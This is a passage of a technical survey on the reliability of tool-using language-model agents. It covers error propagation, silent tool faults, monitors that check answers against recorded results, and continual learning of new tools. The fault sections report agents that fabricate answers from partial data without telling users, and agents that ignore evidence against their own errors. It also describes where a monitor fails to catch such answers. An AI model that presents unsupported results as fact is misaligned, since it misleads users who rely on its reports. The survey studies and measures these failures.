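Checks and retries can recover much of the loss. Suppose a check detects 90% of wrong results and never rejects a right one, and a retry is right 95% of the time. All five calls then end up right in about 96% of tasks. If the check detects only half of the wrong results, this falls to about 88%.

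Repairing errors matters more in longer runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% survive.

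A retry helps only if something changes between the attempts. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) separates transient errors, such as a dropped connection, from fixable ones, such as an empty field that the agent has to fill in. Retrying can do harm when the first attempt worked but its confirmation got lost, because the agent may repeat an action such as a payment. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple retries in this situation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

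### How far an early error carries

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built chains of tool calls in which each result determined the next tool and its input. In chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B made 57.2% of its calls correctly when the researchers supplied correct earlier steps, but 17.9% when it had to continue from its own results. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 steps.

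Llama's skill declined less than this drop suggests. The scoring accepted only calls that matched the one correct chain, and a model that had left this chain could return to it only by luck. Noorain and colleagues rescored each call by whether it correctly continued from the number the model had, even if that number was wrong. By that measure, an earlier error lowered Llama's accuracy by about 15%. The model mostly kept applying the rules about as well as before, but to a wrong number.

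In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran the same tasks with and without a planted error to measure its effect on final answers. In the runs with the error, the software changed one input in the agent's first call just before the call ran, for example from London to Manchester. The agent could not prevent the change, but it could notice that the result was for the wrong city.

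In 1,085 pairs of runs with seven mostly older models, planting an error raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the runs in which the altered calls worked without an error, the share rose by 44.7 points. A panel of language-model judges that did not have the correct values put the rise at only 2.5 points, so a developer relying on such judges would have missed nearly all of the damage.

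### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice faults that occur partway through a task. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, in settings such as travel booking and share trading, and six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. There were 1,920 trials, some without faults and the rest with one fault each. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of them, because in the others the agent never made a call that triggered the fault.

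Three of the four faults returned an explicit error. The fourth, a silent fault, changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| Error: tool unavailable | 273 | 91.2% |
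| Error: unknown parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents treated explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of trials overall, whatever the error required them to do next. They reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with plausible wrong values, but also in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked and the result was correct (last row), a difference of 32 percentage points. Some of their remarks about wrong values therefore probably had nothing to do with the fault. If unrelated remarks were equally common in both groups, agents noticed only about 44% of the wrong values.

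The tasks contain real obstacles, such as failed logins and low balances, so the 26.8% is not necessarily a rate of false alarms. Kraishan left out fault-free trials in which the sampled call itself returned such an error. Agents acknowledged those errors 90% of the time.

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated environment with its state after a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. The figure was 60.4% after a silent fault and 39.9% after a tool became unavailable, the only fault with a clear effect. This comparison misses some of the harm from silent faults. For example, an agent that reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user still leaves the environment in the right state.

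The experiment compared a reasoning model with a standard model from each model family. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often, but they recovered about equally often. Part of the first difference may come from the scoring, which counted a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

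### Asking the agent to check

Kraishan also added a line to the prompt of the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The share of silent faults they treated as problems hardly changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Other prompts have worked better. Sun and colleagues' one-line warning about a broken calculator helped a great deal, although their models had only one result to assess. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks and a prompt that warned of tool failures and listed ways to recover. For silent faults that affected only the first call to a tool, the prompt raised task success from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75% to 27.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but MiniMax M2.7 did not improve (9.50% to 9.25%).

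The prompt in that experiment told agents to look for faults and also explained what to do about them. This may explain why the result differed from Kraishan's, though the models and tasks also differed. Even with the prompt, the nine models recovered from silent faults about 37 percentage points less often than from explicit ones.

### Wrong answers built on partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined the final answers that agents gave users. They gave four agents eight tools that worked with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault into 30 multi-step tasks. Every task had another route to the right answer. A language model compared each final answer with the correct one and put it in one of three groups. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest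 failure if it gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

| Agent's model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. These figures cover only the 2,100 runs with faults, so they do not show how many wrong answers the agents would have given without faults.

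The fabrication rate also varied widely with the type of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% ended in a fabricated answer and 78.1% in an honest failure. To check whether the returned content caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

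When a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. It usually accepted the data the first time and carried on, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". The agent repeated the call more often in only 55 runs, too few to show whether repeating it helps. Repeating the call could not have restored the data in this experiment, because these faults persisted.

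"Fabricated" is a rather harsh label for some of these answers. An agent that receives only half the rows and adds them up correctly has not invented anything, but its answer is wrong and gives the user no hint of the problem.

Telling the agents never to invent values lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not help with partial data, where the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6% and did not change the share of correct answers. This is consistent with Kraishan's finding about reasoning models, which concerned what the models wrote just after a fault rather than whether their final answers were fabricated.

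### Checking answers against the recorded results

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. After an error appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the answer's main values appeared in the recorded tool results, and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. Claude then checked whether the answer addressed the original question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

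The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the share of fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped the Llama agents most, while Claude Haiku's correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and its fabrications by 6.9. The code checks seem to have worked better than a language model's judgment. In an early version, a language model judged whether answers were fabricated, and its 118 rejections included 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

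When the agent received partial data, the full monitor lowered the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs, because no error had appeared and the answer agreed with the data the agent had received.

### One faulty value in three calls

In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, one agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it added up the rows from a read that had returned only half of them. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake in a chain of three calls that queries a database for the sales, adds them up with a calculator and writes the total into a report. The table shows which errors a check after each call could catch.

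| Check | Missing rows | Wrong sum | Total miscopied into the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the query: count the rows separately | Yes | No | No |
| After the calculator: add up the returned rows again | No | Yes | No |
| After writing: compare the report with the calculator's result | No | No | Yes |

Adding up the same rows again gives $32,000 again, and the report matches the calculator. Only the separate count can reveal the missing rows, because it uses information that the faulty result lacks. The count would probably have worked in the experiment, because its result has only one row and the fault could not shorten it. For the same reason, the agent could have asked the database for the total instead of the rows.

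An agent that catches the error after the query needs one extra call to fix it. After the third call, it also has to correct the report, and if it has already emailed the report to a client, it can't take the email back.

Software can check each result as it arrives. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a method that learns simple rules from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive or that two fields are always related in the same way. When a result broke a rule, the agent received a warning and a list of other tools it could use. On difficult tasks with silent faults, this raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a follow-up test, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, so the agents seem to have needed the list of alternatives more than the information that something was wrong.

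Such rules catch only the faults they describe. Among faults modelled on real incidents, the software caught 83% of those that broke a rule about structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text. The missing sales rows wouldn't break a rule about individual prices, since every remaining price is genuine. A rule could detect the missing rows if the database also reported how many rows to expect.

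Agents sometimes fail to correct an error even when they have evidence against it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Some agents changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the same problem recurred. The sample includes only failed runs, so it excludes runs in which an agent used such evidence to recover.

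## Learning 50 tools in four batches: forgetting and replay

An agent can also become less reliable between versions if training it to use new tools makes it worse at using old ones. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this loss in *LLMs in the Imaginarium*. They taught a language model 50 tools in four rounds of supervised fine-tuning, once without replay and once with it, and after each round they tested the model on every tool it had learned so far.

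### Making the training examples

The 50 tools were APIs, services that a program can call over the internet. They included Google search, Wikipedia, weather forecasts, sports results and WolframAlpha, which answers mathematics and science questions. Fine-tuning by imitation needs many examples of correct calls, so Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT produce them by trial and error.

For each tool, ChatGPT read the description, made up a plausible user request and tried to fulfil it with up to four calls. It saw each call's result, including any error message, and could correct its next call. It then judged whether it had succeeded and made up another request. Its prompt contained its recent attempts in full and, at the start of each attempt, a list of all its earlier requests so that it would not repeat them. With the weather tool, removing the full record of recent attempts lowered the share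 of usable examples from 78.3% to 51.7%. For instance, ChatGPT kept asking for forecasts by day of the week, which the tool does not accept.

ChatGPT made 60 attempts per tool, and GPT-4 filtered out the invalid ones. The researchers set aside 15 examples per tool for testing and corrected them by hand. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the rest into about 140 training examples per tool, or about 7,000 in total. The test requests therefore came from the same source as the training requests. ChatGPT's instructions had also steered it towards requests that need only one call, so the experiment does not cover chains of calls.

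Wang and colleagues' main score, which they call correctness, is full-call accuracy, with ChatGPT judging any free-text inputs. They did not score final answers because many of the tools return information that changes from day to day.

### Four rounds of training

Wang and colleagues randomly split the tools into four batches of 12 or 13 and trained the model on one batch per round. With replay, each round also included 10% of the examples for every earlier tool, or about 14 per tool. To preserve the model's general abilities, they added 2,000 examples per round from Flan-V2, a collection of general instructions and answers.

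| Stage | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | All 50 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 80.6% | | | | |
| After round 2, no replay | 1.7% | 87.7% | | | |
| After round 2, replay | 76.1% | 84.1% | | | |
| After round 3, no replay | 0.0% | 56.9% | 68.9% | | |
| After round 3, replay | 70.6% | 84.1% | 65.6% | | |
| After round 4, no replay | 0.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 71.8% | 34.7% |
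| After round 4, replay | 65.0% | 88.7% | 66.1% | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| All tools trained at once | 73.3% | 87.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% | 74.1% |

Without replay, one further round of training reduced the score on the first batch from 80.6% to 1.7% (3 of 180 questions). With replay, the score was still 76.1%. Only about 170 of the roughly 4,000 examples in that round were replayed, and training used each replayed example once. Fourteen examples per tool seem too few to teach these tools from scratch, so the model had probably kept much of what it had learned and needed only a few examples to use it. Training a fresh model on the same 14 examples per tool would test this, but Wang and colleagues do not report this test.

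After all four rounds, the model with replay scored 72.8% over all 50 tools, compared with 74.1% for a model trained on everything at once. The difference is 10 questions out of 750, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model forgot older tools more severely. The first batch's results fit this, but the third batch ended with a lower score than the second (25.0% against 38.5%), although the model had learned it more recently. Wang and colleagues used only one random split of the tools, which makes it hard to know how much the losses depended on how the tools were grouped.

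General ability hardly changed. Over the four rounds, the score on MMLU rose from 37.2 to 38.5, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 39.5 to 39.1. The experiment had no comparison run without the Flan-V2 examples, so it can't show whether they prevented a loss.

### The first batch kept slipping

Even with replay, the score on the first batch fell by about five points in each later round, from 80.6% to 76.1%, 70.6% and finally 65.0%. Average forgetting, calculated by batch rather than by tool and with improvements counted as zero loss, was 5.2 points with replay and 57.9 without. With replay, all of the loss came from the first batch, which fell by 15.6 points.

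Nearly half of that 15.6-point loss may have come from the growing number of tools rather than from the order of training. The model knew only 12 tools after the first round but had to choose among 50 by the end. The model that learned all 50 at once also had to choose among 50, and it scored 73.3% on the first batch, 7.3 points below the starting 80.6%.

Some of the tools also overlap. For a question about the causes of climate change, only the Wikipedia tool counted as correct, although Google search could also have answered it. If a later batch contained a tool that overlapped with an older one, the model could lose points on an old question by reasonably choosing the newer tool.

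The other 8.3 points, or 15 of the 180 questions, are the gap between replay and training on everything at once. This gap may also be partly luck. A larger share of old examples might have narrowed it, but Wang and colleagues tried only 10%. At that share, the fourth round needed about 520 old examples, and a model with 1,000 old tools would need about 14,000. Replay has also given weaker results with video tools, which the next section covers.

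### Tool names in the weights or in the prompt

Wang and colleagues left the tool descriptions out of the fine-tuned model's prompt, so the model had to memorize every tool's name and input format. To look up notices for Union City station on BART, the rail network around San Francisco, it needed the tool name "BART - Advisory information", the command "bsa" and the station code "UCTY". In one published example, a fine-tuned model got the tool and command right but wrote "UNION" for the station.

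Leaving out the descriptions saved a lot of space. The documentation for all 50 tools took about 7,000 tokens, and Llama 2, one of the models in the study, had a context window of only 4,096. Current models have much larger context windows, but some developers still want short prompts. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) trained small models to plan calls to 23 tools for managing industrial equipment. Removing the descriptions shortened the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128.

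Shemla and colleagues' results show that a model can depend entirely on its weights to choose tools when it doesn't see their descriptions. Before fine-tuning, Google's Gemma 4 E4B had an F1 score of 0.47 for choosing the right tools with the descriptions and zero without them. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.635 without them. The test had only 30 scenarios and did not include the fine-tuned model with the descriptions, so the improvement is not evidence against showing them. Shemla and colleagues also point out that a model trained this way needs more training when the set of tools changes.

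Other recent work also stores tool knowledge in the model's weights. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool its own token and trains the model to reproduce the tool's documentation from that token. The model made exactly the right calls for 74.05% of 185 test requests, compared with 62.70% for the best system that searched for the tools first. However, *ToolSense* (2026) reports that models with 4 to 12 billion parameters forgot knowledge stored this way between two stages of fine-tuning. Those models may have been trained on text about the test's public tools before fine-tuning, so the results might differ for a company's private tools.

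An agent whose prompt includes tool descriptions can copy a tool's name and input format from them, so a fall from 80.6% to 1.7% is much less likely. Fine-tuning can still damage its judgement about when to call a tool. In each of Wang and colleagues' rounds without replay, the right tool in the tool examples was always a new one. Training on such data could teach an agent to prefer new tools even when its prompt also lists the old ones. A later section covers how Seo and colleagues tried to protect an agent's earlier skills while adding vision tools.

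A strong model may not need fine-tuning, which carries a risk of forgetting. When GPT-4 was given the documentation and the eight training examples most similar to each request, it made 76.3% of its calls correctly. The best fine-tuned model, Mistral 7B, reached 76.8%. The smallest Llama 2 model did much better with fine-tuning (73.3%) than with examples in the prompt (41.7%).

### Larger models forget too

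A larger model might forget less because it has more weights in which to store what it learns. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs*, using six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters from Meta's open-weight OPT family. The models learned one tool at a time, writing calls such as "ADD(23, 35)" for a program to carry out. The researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

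The first test had four arithmetic tools. The second had seven, with more varied and ambiguous wording. The third had four language tools for judgments such as whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. The table shows the share of correct final answers, averaged over all the tools, after the model had learned the last one.

| Test | Model size | No replay | Replay |
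|---|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic tools | 125 million | 25.0% | 99.9% |
| Four arithmetic tools | 13 billion | 25.0% | 100.0% |
| Seven arithmetic tools | 125 million | 38.4% | 96.1% |
| Seven arithmetic tools | 13 billion | 33.2% | 97.7% |
| Four language tools | 125 million | 23.4% | 91.3% |
| Four language tools | 13 billion | 23.5% | 91.4% |

A model about 100 times larger retained no more. A score of exactly 25.0% with four tools means that the model was always right with the last tool and always wrong with the other three. It had probably learned to write the last tool's name whatever the question, since that was the answer in every example in its latest training data. This would also explain why a little replay helps so much, because with even a few old examples in the data, the last tool's name is no longer always the right answer.

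For the four-tool tests, the store of old examples held only 256 at a time, while each arithmetic tool in the first test had 8,000 training examples. Replaying examples from this store throughout training roughly doubled the training time. With replay, the models called the right language tool more than 99% of the time, and nearly all the remaining wrong answers came from the tools themselves.

Huang and colleagues also trained models to answer the questions directly, without tools. On the harder arithmetic test, the 13-billion-parameter models with and without tools ended with almost the same average accuracy, at 33.2% and 32.5%. The model without tools appeared to forget much less (39.5% against 78.4%), but it had less accuracy to lose, averaging 47.2% just after learning each task, compared with 99.0% for the model with tools. Forgetting is measured here as a share of each task's best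 score, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

The experiment is good evidence that model size alone does not prevent forgetting. But it can't establish how much replay a current agent would need, because OPT dates from 2022 and choosing between addition and division is far easier than choosing among 50 web services. Huang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, trained only by imitation. A later section covers whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

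### Keeping earlier calls in the prompt

In a small pilot from May 2026, *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs*, Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta changed what the model could see instead of replaying old examples. They trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on four blocks of tools in sequence. The task was to predict the next call in conversations from API-Bank, in which an assistant calls tools. One version saw the earlier calls and their results. For the other version, the researchers removed both from the prompt in training and testing.

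After the last block, full-call accuracy was 56.9% for the version that was given the earlier calls and 39.2% for the other version. This gain doesn't necessarily mean that the first version had learned or remembered more. If an earlier call returned an appointment number that the next call needs, a model that isn't given the number can't fill it in, however well it has learned the tool.

When the model saw the earlier calls, wrong-tool calls fell from 102 to 12 across 440 test cases, but missing or unreadable calls rose from 45 to 101. The share of cases in which it named the right tool therefore rose only from 66.6% to 74.3%.

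Average forgetting was larger in the version that saw the earlier calls, at 13.5 percentage points compared with 10.4. However, Reddy B and colleagues measured it on only 32 examples per block, so the difference across the three old blocks is three answers (13 lost out of 96 compared with 10).

The full test set gives the opposite result for tool names. Without the earlier calls, the share of correct tool names in the first block fell from about 87% just after training to 64.3% at the end. With them, the final share was 73.8%, and most scores across all blocks and stages were between 71% and 85%. The pilot therefore gives no good reason to think that seeing earlier calls increases forgetting. However, the pilot was a single run, and the version with the earlier calls trained on 25.1% more tokens, which could account for part of its higher accuracy.

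### Adding one tool to a medical agent

In *MMedAgent*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested adding a single tool to an agent for medical images. The agent already had six tools, including one that finds organs and lesions and one that writes chest X-ray reports. It had learned to use them from 48,000 examples, with all its tasks mixed together, and it chose the right tool every time in the researchers' test.

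Li and colleagues then made up a seventh tool, "Pseudo Tool", and generated 5,000 examples for it. Within 2,000 training steps, the agent chose the new tool correctly every time, and its choice of old tools did not get worse. This looks much better than Wang and colleagues' result without replay, but the test was far easier. It added one tool instead of a dozen, used 30 new questions and scored only the choice of tool, not the inputs. Even with a perfect score on 30 questions, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

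It is also unclear why the agent kept its old skills. Li and colleagues don't say whether they mixed examples of the old tools into the second round of training, so the result can't count as evidence for replay. They also set the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, to one two-hundredth of its earlier peak. Such small steps could have protected the old skills even without replay.

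Li and colleagues suggest replacing the old tool's name with the new one's, without retraining, when a better model appears for a job the agent already does. They did not report a test of this. It should work as long as the new tool takes the same inputs and returns its results in a form the agent can already read.

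## A stored prompt for each video tool: COLT

Replay requires keeping old examples, which privacy rules may forbid. In *COLT*, Liu, Shi and Liang (2025) tried storing a small set of learned vectors instead. Their model, COLT (short for "continual tool usage"), answers questions about videos and learns ten tools in sequence. A later version of the paper, by Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

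Eight of the tools each do one task: recognise actions, find when an action happens, describe events, read on-screen text, transcribe speech, detect how objects relate to each other, outline objects, or make a video from a written description. Of the other two, one combines action recognition with speech transcription, and the other combines it with outlining objects.

For training and testing, Liu and colleagues built VideoToolBench, a set of short conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They generated 5,000 per tool, removed faulty ones and used nine tenths of the rest for training, or up to 4,500 per tool. In one example, a user asks the model to segment (outline) the objects in a video. The model writes a brief thought and a call to "video-object-segmentation". The next message confirms that the tool has run, and the model tells the user.

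### Fifty vectors and a similarity search

COLT's memory is a codebook of 50 vectors, which Liu and colleagues call prompts, although they are lists of numbers rather than text. An encoder turns each instruction into a vector, and COLT compares it with all 50 by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. COLT then adds the three most similar vectors to the language model's input, alongside the video and the instruction, as a learned hint about which tool to call.

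Codebook vectors aren't reserved for particular tools. Requests to transcribe speech and requests to read text should come to select different sets of vectors, because people word them differently. Training on a new tool then changes mainly the vectors that its instructions select, and the others retain what was learned earlier. Earlier learning is less protected if a new tool's instructions resemble an old tool's, since both would select the same vectors.

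### Three stages of training

The first stage trains only a layer that converts video features into a form the language model can read. The second trains only the codebook and the instruction encoder. The third trains everything, including the language model, Vicuna-7B, except the vision encoder. The last two stages also use 765,000 general examples about images and videos. Liu and colleagues rewrote these so that each has an empty list of tool calls, which should teach the model when it needs no tool.

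Choosing the top three vectors makes the encoder hard to train, because training works by finding how a small change in each weight would change the error. Suppose the four best similarities are 0.81, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.70. A small change to the encoder might raise the last one to 0.71, but the same three vectors would still go into the model and the error would not change. The error therefore gives no direction for adjusting the encoder's weights.

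To get round this, Liu and colleagues use a straight-through estimator. When the training signal passes back through the selection step, this method treats the step as if it had simply handed on the encoder's own vector. The gradient is only approximate, but it gives the encoder a direction. They also add two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lVert \text{sg}[H] - P \rVert^2 + 0.25\,\lVert H - \text{sg}[P] \rVert^2$$

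Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the correct response, $H$ is the embedding of the instruction, and $P$ is a selected vector. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first added term pulls the selected vectors towards the instruction's embedding, and the second more gently pulls that embedding towards the vectors. Both terms seem essential. On MVBench, a test of 20 video-understanding tasks, the score fell from 51.8 to 37.7 without the first term and to 40.3 without the second.

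### Accuracy and forgetting

Liu and colleagues taught the tools in five groups of two or in ten groups of one. Average accuracy is the mean share of correct tool calls over all the tools after the last group has been taught.

| Method | Accuracy, five groups | Forgetting, five groups | Accuracy, ten groups | Forgetting, ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training, no replay | 48.6 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 39.7 |
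| Replay, 10 examples per tool | 52.9 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 36.3 |
| Replay, 30 examples per tool | 55.2 | 30.2 | 49.3 | 35.5 |
| Replay, 50 examples per tool | 59.3 | 27.4 | 50.2 | 32.7 |
| L2P | 72.4 | 8.3 | 65.7 | 12.4 |
| DualPrompt | 75.1 | 6.9 | 68.6 | 7.5 |
| CODA-Prompt | 76.3 | 7.0 | 71.0 | 7.2 |
| COLT | 79.8 | 5.8 | 74.7 | 6.4 |

The methods differ much more in how much they forgot than in how well they first learned each tool. With ten groups, nine of the ten tools are old by the end, so adding 0.9 times the forgetting to the final accuracy gives the average of each tool's best accuracy. This average is about 78% for sequential training and about 80% for both COLT and replay of 50 examples. Sequential training evidently taught each tool nearly as well as COLT did, then lost about half of its accuracy on the old ones.

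L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt, which were designed for image classification, also store learned prompts. All three scored at least 13 points above the best replay result. COLT beat CODA-Prompt by only 3.5 points with five groups and 3.7 with ten, and the results have no error bars. Most of COLT's advantage over replay therefore seems to come from storing prompts rather than from its particular design.

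### Why replay did so little here

In the four-batch experiment with 50 web services, Wang and colleagues replayed about 14 examples per tool and almost matched a model trained on everything at once. Liu and colleagues replayed 50 examples per tool but gained only about 8 to 11 points over training without replay.

The likely explanation is the share of old examples rather than their number. Fifty is about 1% of a tool's 4,500 training examples, whereas 14 was 10% of a tool's 140. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but other experiments are consistent with it. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) taught eight new writing tasks, such as composing haiku and simplifying sentences, to two models already trained on 50 text datasets. Replaying 1% of the old data was enough for the models to keep 98.0% and 99.8% of the performance that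 separate training on each task would give.

That 1% meant 1,000 examples from each of 50 datasets. A new task had at most 100,000 examples, so old examples made up at least a third of the training mix, and the result is not a counterexample. Replaying 0.25% kept performance almost stable when the model learned a single new task, and even then at least 11% of the mix was old. Xu and colleagues also tested replay with the model that has a separate token for each tool. They kept 50 of 398 old examples while training on 367 new ones, and accuracy on the old tools fell only from 60.6% to 58.3%.

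The table compares the four experiments by how much of each round's training consisted of old examples, counting only examples of tools or tasks:

| What the model learned | Old examples kept | Old share of a round's training |
|---|---|---|
| Video tools, ten groups | 50 of about 4,500 per tool | 1%, rising to 9% |
| 50 web services | 14 of about 140 per tool | 9%, rising to 23% |
| Tools with their own tokens | 50 of 398 in total | 12% |
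| Writing tasks | 1,000 of 100,000 per dataset | At least a third |

Replay worked well in the last three, where old examples made up a larger share. The true share for the video tools may be even smaller. It is unclear from the description of the method whether each round also included the 765,000 general examples, but if it did, the share was below 0.1%.

Repeating the old examples throughout training can raise their share of the training data without storing more of them. Huang and colleagues did this successfully with their small store. Liu and colleagues could have done the same with their 50 examples, so their result is weak evidence against replay in general.

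The share of old examples can't fully explain how much they helped, though. With five groups, old examples made up at most about 4% of the tool examples in a round, less than with ten groups, yet 50 examples per tool helped slightly more (10.7 points compared with 7.9). Having fewer rounds in which to forget may also have mattered. The models and tasks differed across the four experiments, so a proper test would vary the share while holding them fixed.

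Research on keeping general abilities has mostly found that replay works. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replaying data that approximates what the model first trained on cut forgetting to about a third when training adapters. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting, although a model's limited capacity keeps forgetting from falling below a certain level. The paper also notes that a language model can generate approximate replay data itself, so a developer who no longer has the old data may still be able to use replay. Losing the old data would matter even less for VideoToolBench, because GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations and could write more.

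### One token per tool, with the model frozen

Storing tool knowledge in separate vectors is an older idea. In *ToolkenGPT*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave each tool one learned token and left all the language model's own weights frozen. A language model picks its next word by scoring every token in its vocabulary against its current internal state $h$. ToolkenGPT adds one row of numbers per tool to the table of word vectors:

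$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left([W_{\text{words}}; W_{\text{tools}}]\,h\right)$$

If a tool's token scores highest, the system pauses and shows the model a few examples of that tool, which the model uses to write the inputs. The system then runs the tool and inserts the result into the text.

Adding a tool adds a row, and the existing rows can stay the same. A new token can still take probability away from an old one, so the model may call the new tool where it used to call the old one. But the relative odds of any two old tools stay the same for a given text, because they depend only on those tools' rows and on $h$. Fine-tuning the whole model may change those odds. Hao and colleagues did not add tools one after another in their main experiments, so those experiments don't show how much this helps.

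Training so few numbers reduced accuracy only slightly. On 68 one-step mathematics questions with 13 tools, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 55% correctly with tool tokens and 62% with an adapter, a difference of about five questions. Training the tokens took two minutes on one consumer graphics card, while training the adapter took 40 minutes on eight data-centre cards. The token method also handled 234 database queries as separate tools. *ToolWeaver* (2026) objects that the vocabulary grows with every tool and that tokens learned separately do not capture how tools relate to each other.

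COLT's codebook stays at 50 vectors however many tools are added, but COLT does not keep the language model frozen. Its third stage changes both the language model that reads the vectors and the encoder that selects them, so an old vector can stop working even if it hasn't changed. Skipping that stage lowered the MVBench score from 51.8 to 49.2. Liu and colleagues did not report how much the version without that stage forgot, which would have shown whether the codebook alone can prevent the model from forgetting old tools. The next section covers a different approach, in which Seo and colleagues restrict which directions a new tool's adapter can change.

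### A correct call is only part of the task

The 79.8% accuracy measures how often the model calls tools correctly, and these tools are easy to call. The paper's example calls have no inputs, so a correct call requires little more than the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues' model had to remember details such as station codes. The example requests also nearly name the tool. GPT-3.5 produced new conversations by rewording existing ones, so the test instructions probably closely resemble the training instructions. This suits a method that selects vectors by similarity, but the method could do much worse when users describe a problem without mentioning transcription or segmentation.

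COLT's final answers were often wrong. Liu and colleagues had a GPT model grade answers to questions that needed one of three tools. After learning the tools in five groups, COLT scored 74.8% on questions that needed action recognition, 22.6% on speech transcription and 21.3% on object relations. Forgetting explains little of this, because a version that learned all ten tools at once scored only 77.9%, 24.2% and 24.0%. The scores do not show whether the specialists made mistakes or COLT misused correct results. COLT still beat three other video models by wide margins, but those models answered without the specialists.

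Learning the tools in sequence slightly reduced COLT's general ability. Its MVBench score was 53.4 when it learned all the tools together, 51.8 when it learned them in five successive groups and 50.6 with ten. *ReTool-Video*, a tool-using video agent from 2026, has since scored 72.9 on the same benchmark.

The comparison also uses only ten tools, two of which just combine other specialists on the list. Their descriptions would fit easily in a current model's prompt, but the comparison doesn't include an agent that simply reads them. A codebook would be more useful with hundreds of tools, but then many more tools would have to share its 50 vectors. Increasing the codebook from 50 vectors to 60 did not improve the MVBench score, but that test used the same ten tools and did not measure forgetting.

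## Adding vision specialists to a trained agent: COTEX

COLT, from Liu and colleagues, stores part of what it learns in a codebook but still retrains its language model. COTEX (continual tool-space extension), from Seo and colleagues, instead leaves the existing weights fixed and restricts what each new adapter can change. Seo and colleagues used it to add three specialists to an agent that could already crop images, search the web and run code. The first, SVTRv2, reads text in photographs. The second, Grounding DINO, finds objects that match a phrase, and the third, Depth Anything, estimates how far away things are.

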